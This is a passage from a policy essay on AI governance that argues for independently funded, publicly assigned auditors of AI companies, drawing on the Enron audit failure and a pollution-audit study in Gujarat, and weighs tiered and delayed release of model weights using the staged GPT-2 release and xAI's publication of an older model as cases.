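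Financial auditing shows that the worry is realistic. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about \$25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and \$27 million for other services to it. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt the following year.

The best reply is that the rules create this dependence and different rules can reduce it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in a 2013 study of factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

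A law could apply the same design to AI companies. Access would be a legal right, a levy on developers would fund the auditors, and a public body would assign them. Brundage and colleagues want similar safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and companies, and terms that stop a company from choosing an auditor for its leniency.

Auditing AI would be harder than measuring smoke, because an audit produces no equally simple reading to recheck and few people are qualified to conduct one. Cofone and Strandburg also warn that every intermediary can develop interests of its own, so a government inspector might protect a company the government depends on.

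If weights were published, outsiders could study a model without anyone's permission. Auditors inside the company see more but are few, and the public has to trust them. Outsiders can use open models, or small models similar to closed ones, to develop tests that the auditors then run on the frontier model.

### Tiered and delayed release

Audits could also help decide which models are safe to publish. Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer has shown it to be. At present, one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one after little testing. Licences do little to prevent misuse of published models. For example, Chinese researchers allegedly used one of Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which its licence forbids.

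Under a tiered system, a model might go first to auditors and selected defenders, then to the public through a monitored service, and finally to everyone as a download. The monitored service provides evidence about what people try to do with the model, but much less about what they could do without the safeguards. Before the model is released as a download, testers would have to run a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

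OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a small version in February and ending with the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built and published a copy of similar size, so withholding the full model no longer did much to limit access.

A mandate could instead let companies wait before publishing a model's weights, for example until a year after its launch. xAI did roughly this by choice in August 2025, when it published the weights of its best model from the year before. At the current pace of open-weight models, people could usually download an equally capable model by the end of the delay, so the company would lose little revenue. Researchers could study a far larger model than most they use today and check the company's claims about it.

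A year's delay would also give defenders time, preventing 94% of the harm from a new hacking ability if that harm halves every three months, but only 29% if it halves every two years. Some models would therefore still be too dangerous to publish after a year, particularly if no open-weight developer had caught up. The law would need to exempt them, and someone other than the developer would have to decide when the exemption applied.

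Requiring open release only after a delay would do little for people who want to slow the AI race or weaken the leading companies, since competitors would receive only last year's model. It would also mean that only auditors could examine the newest models.
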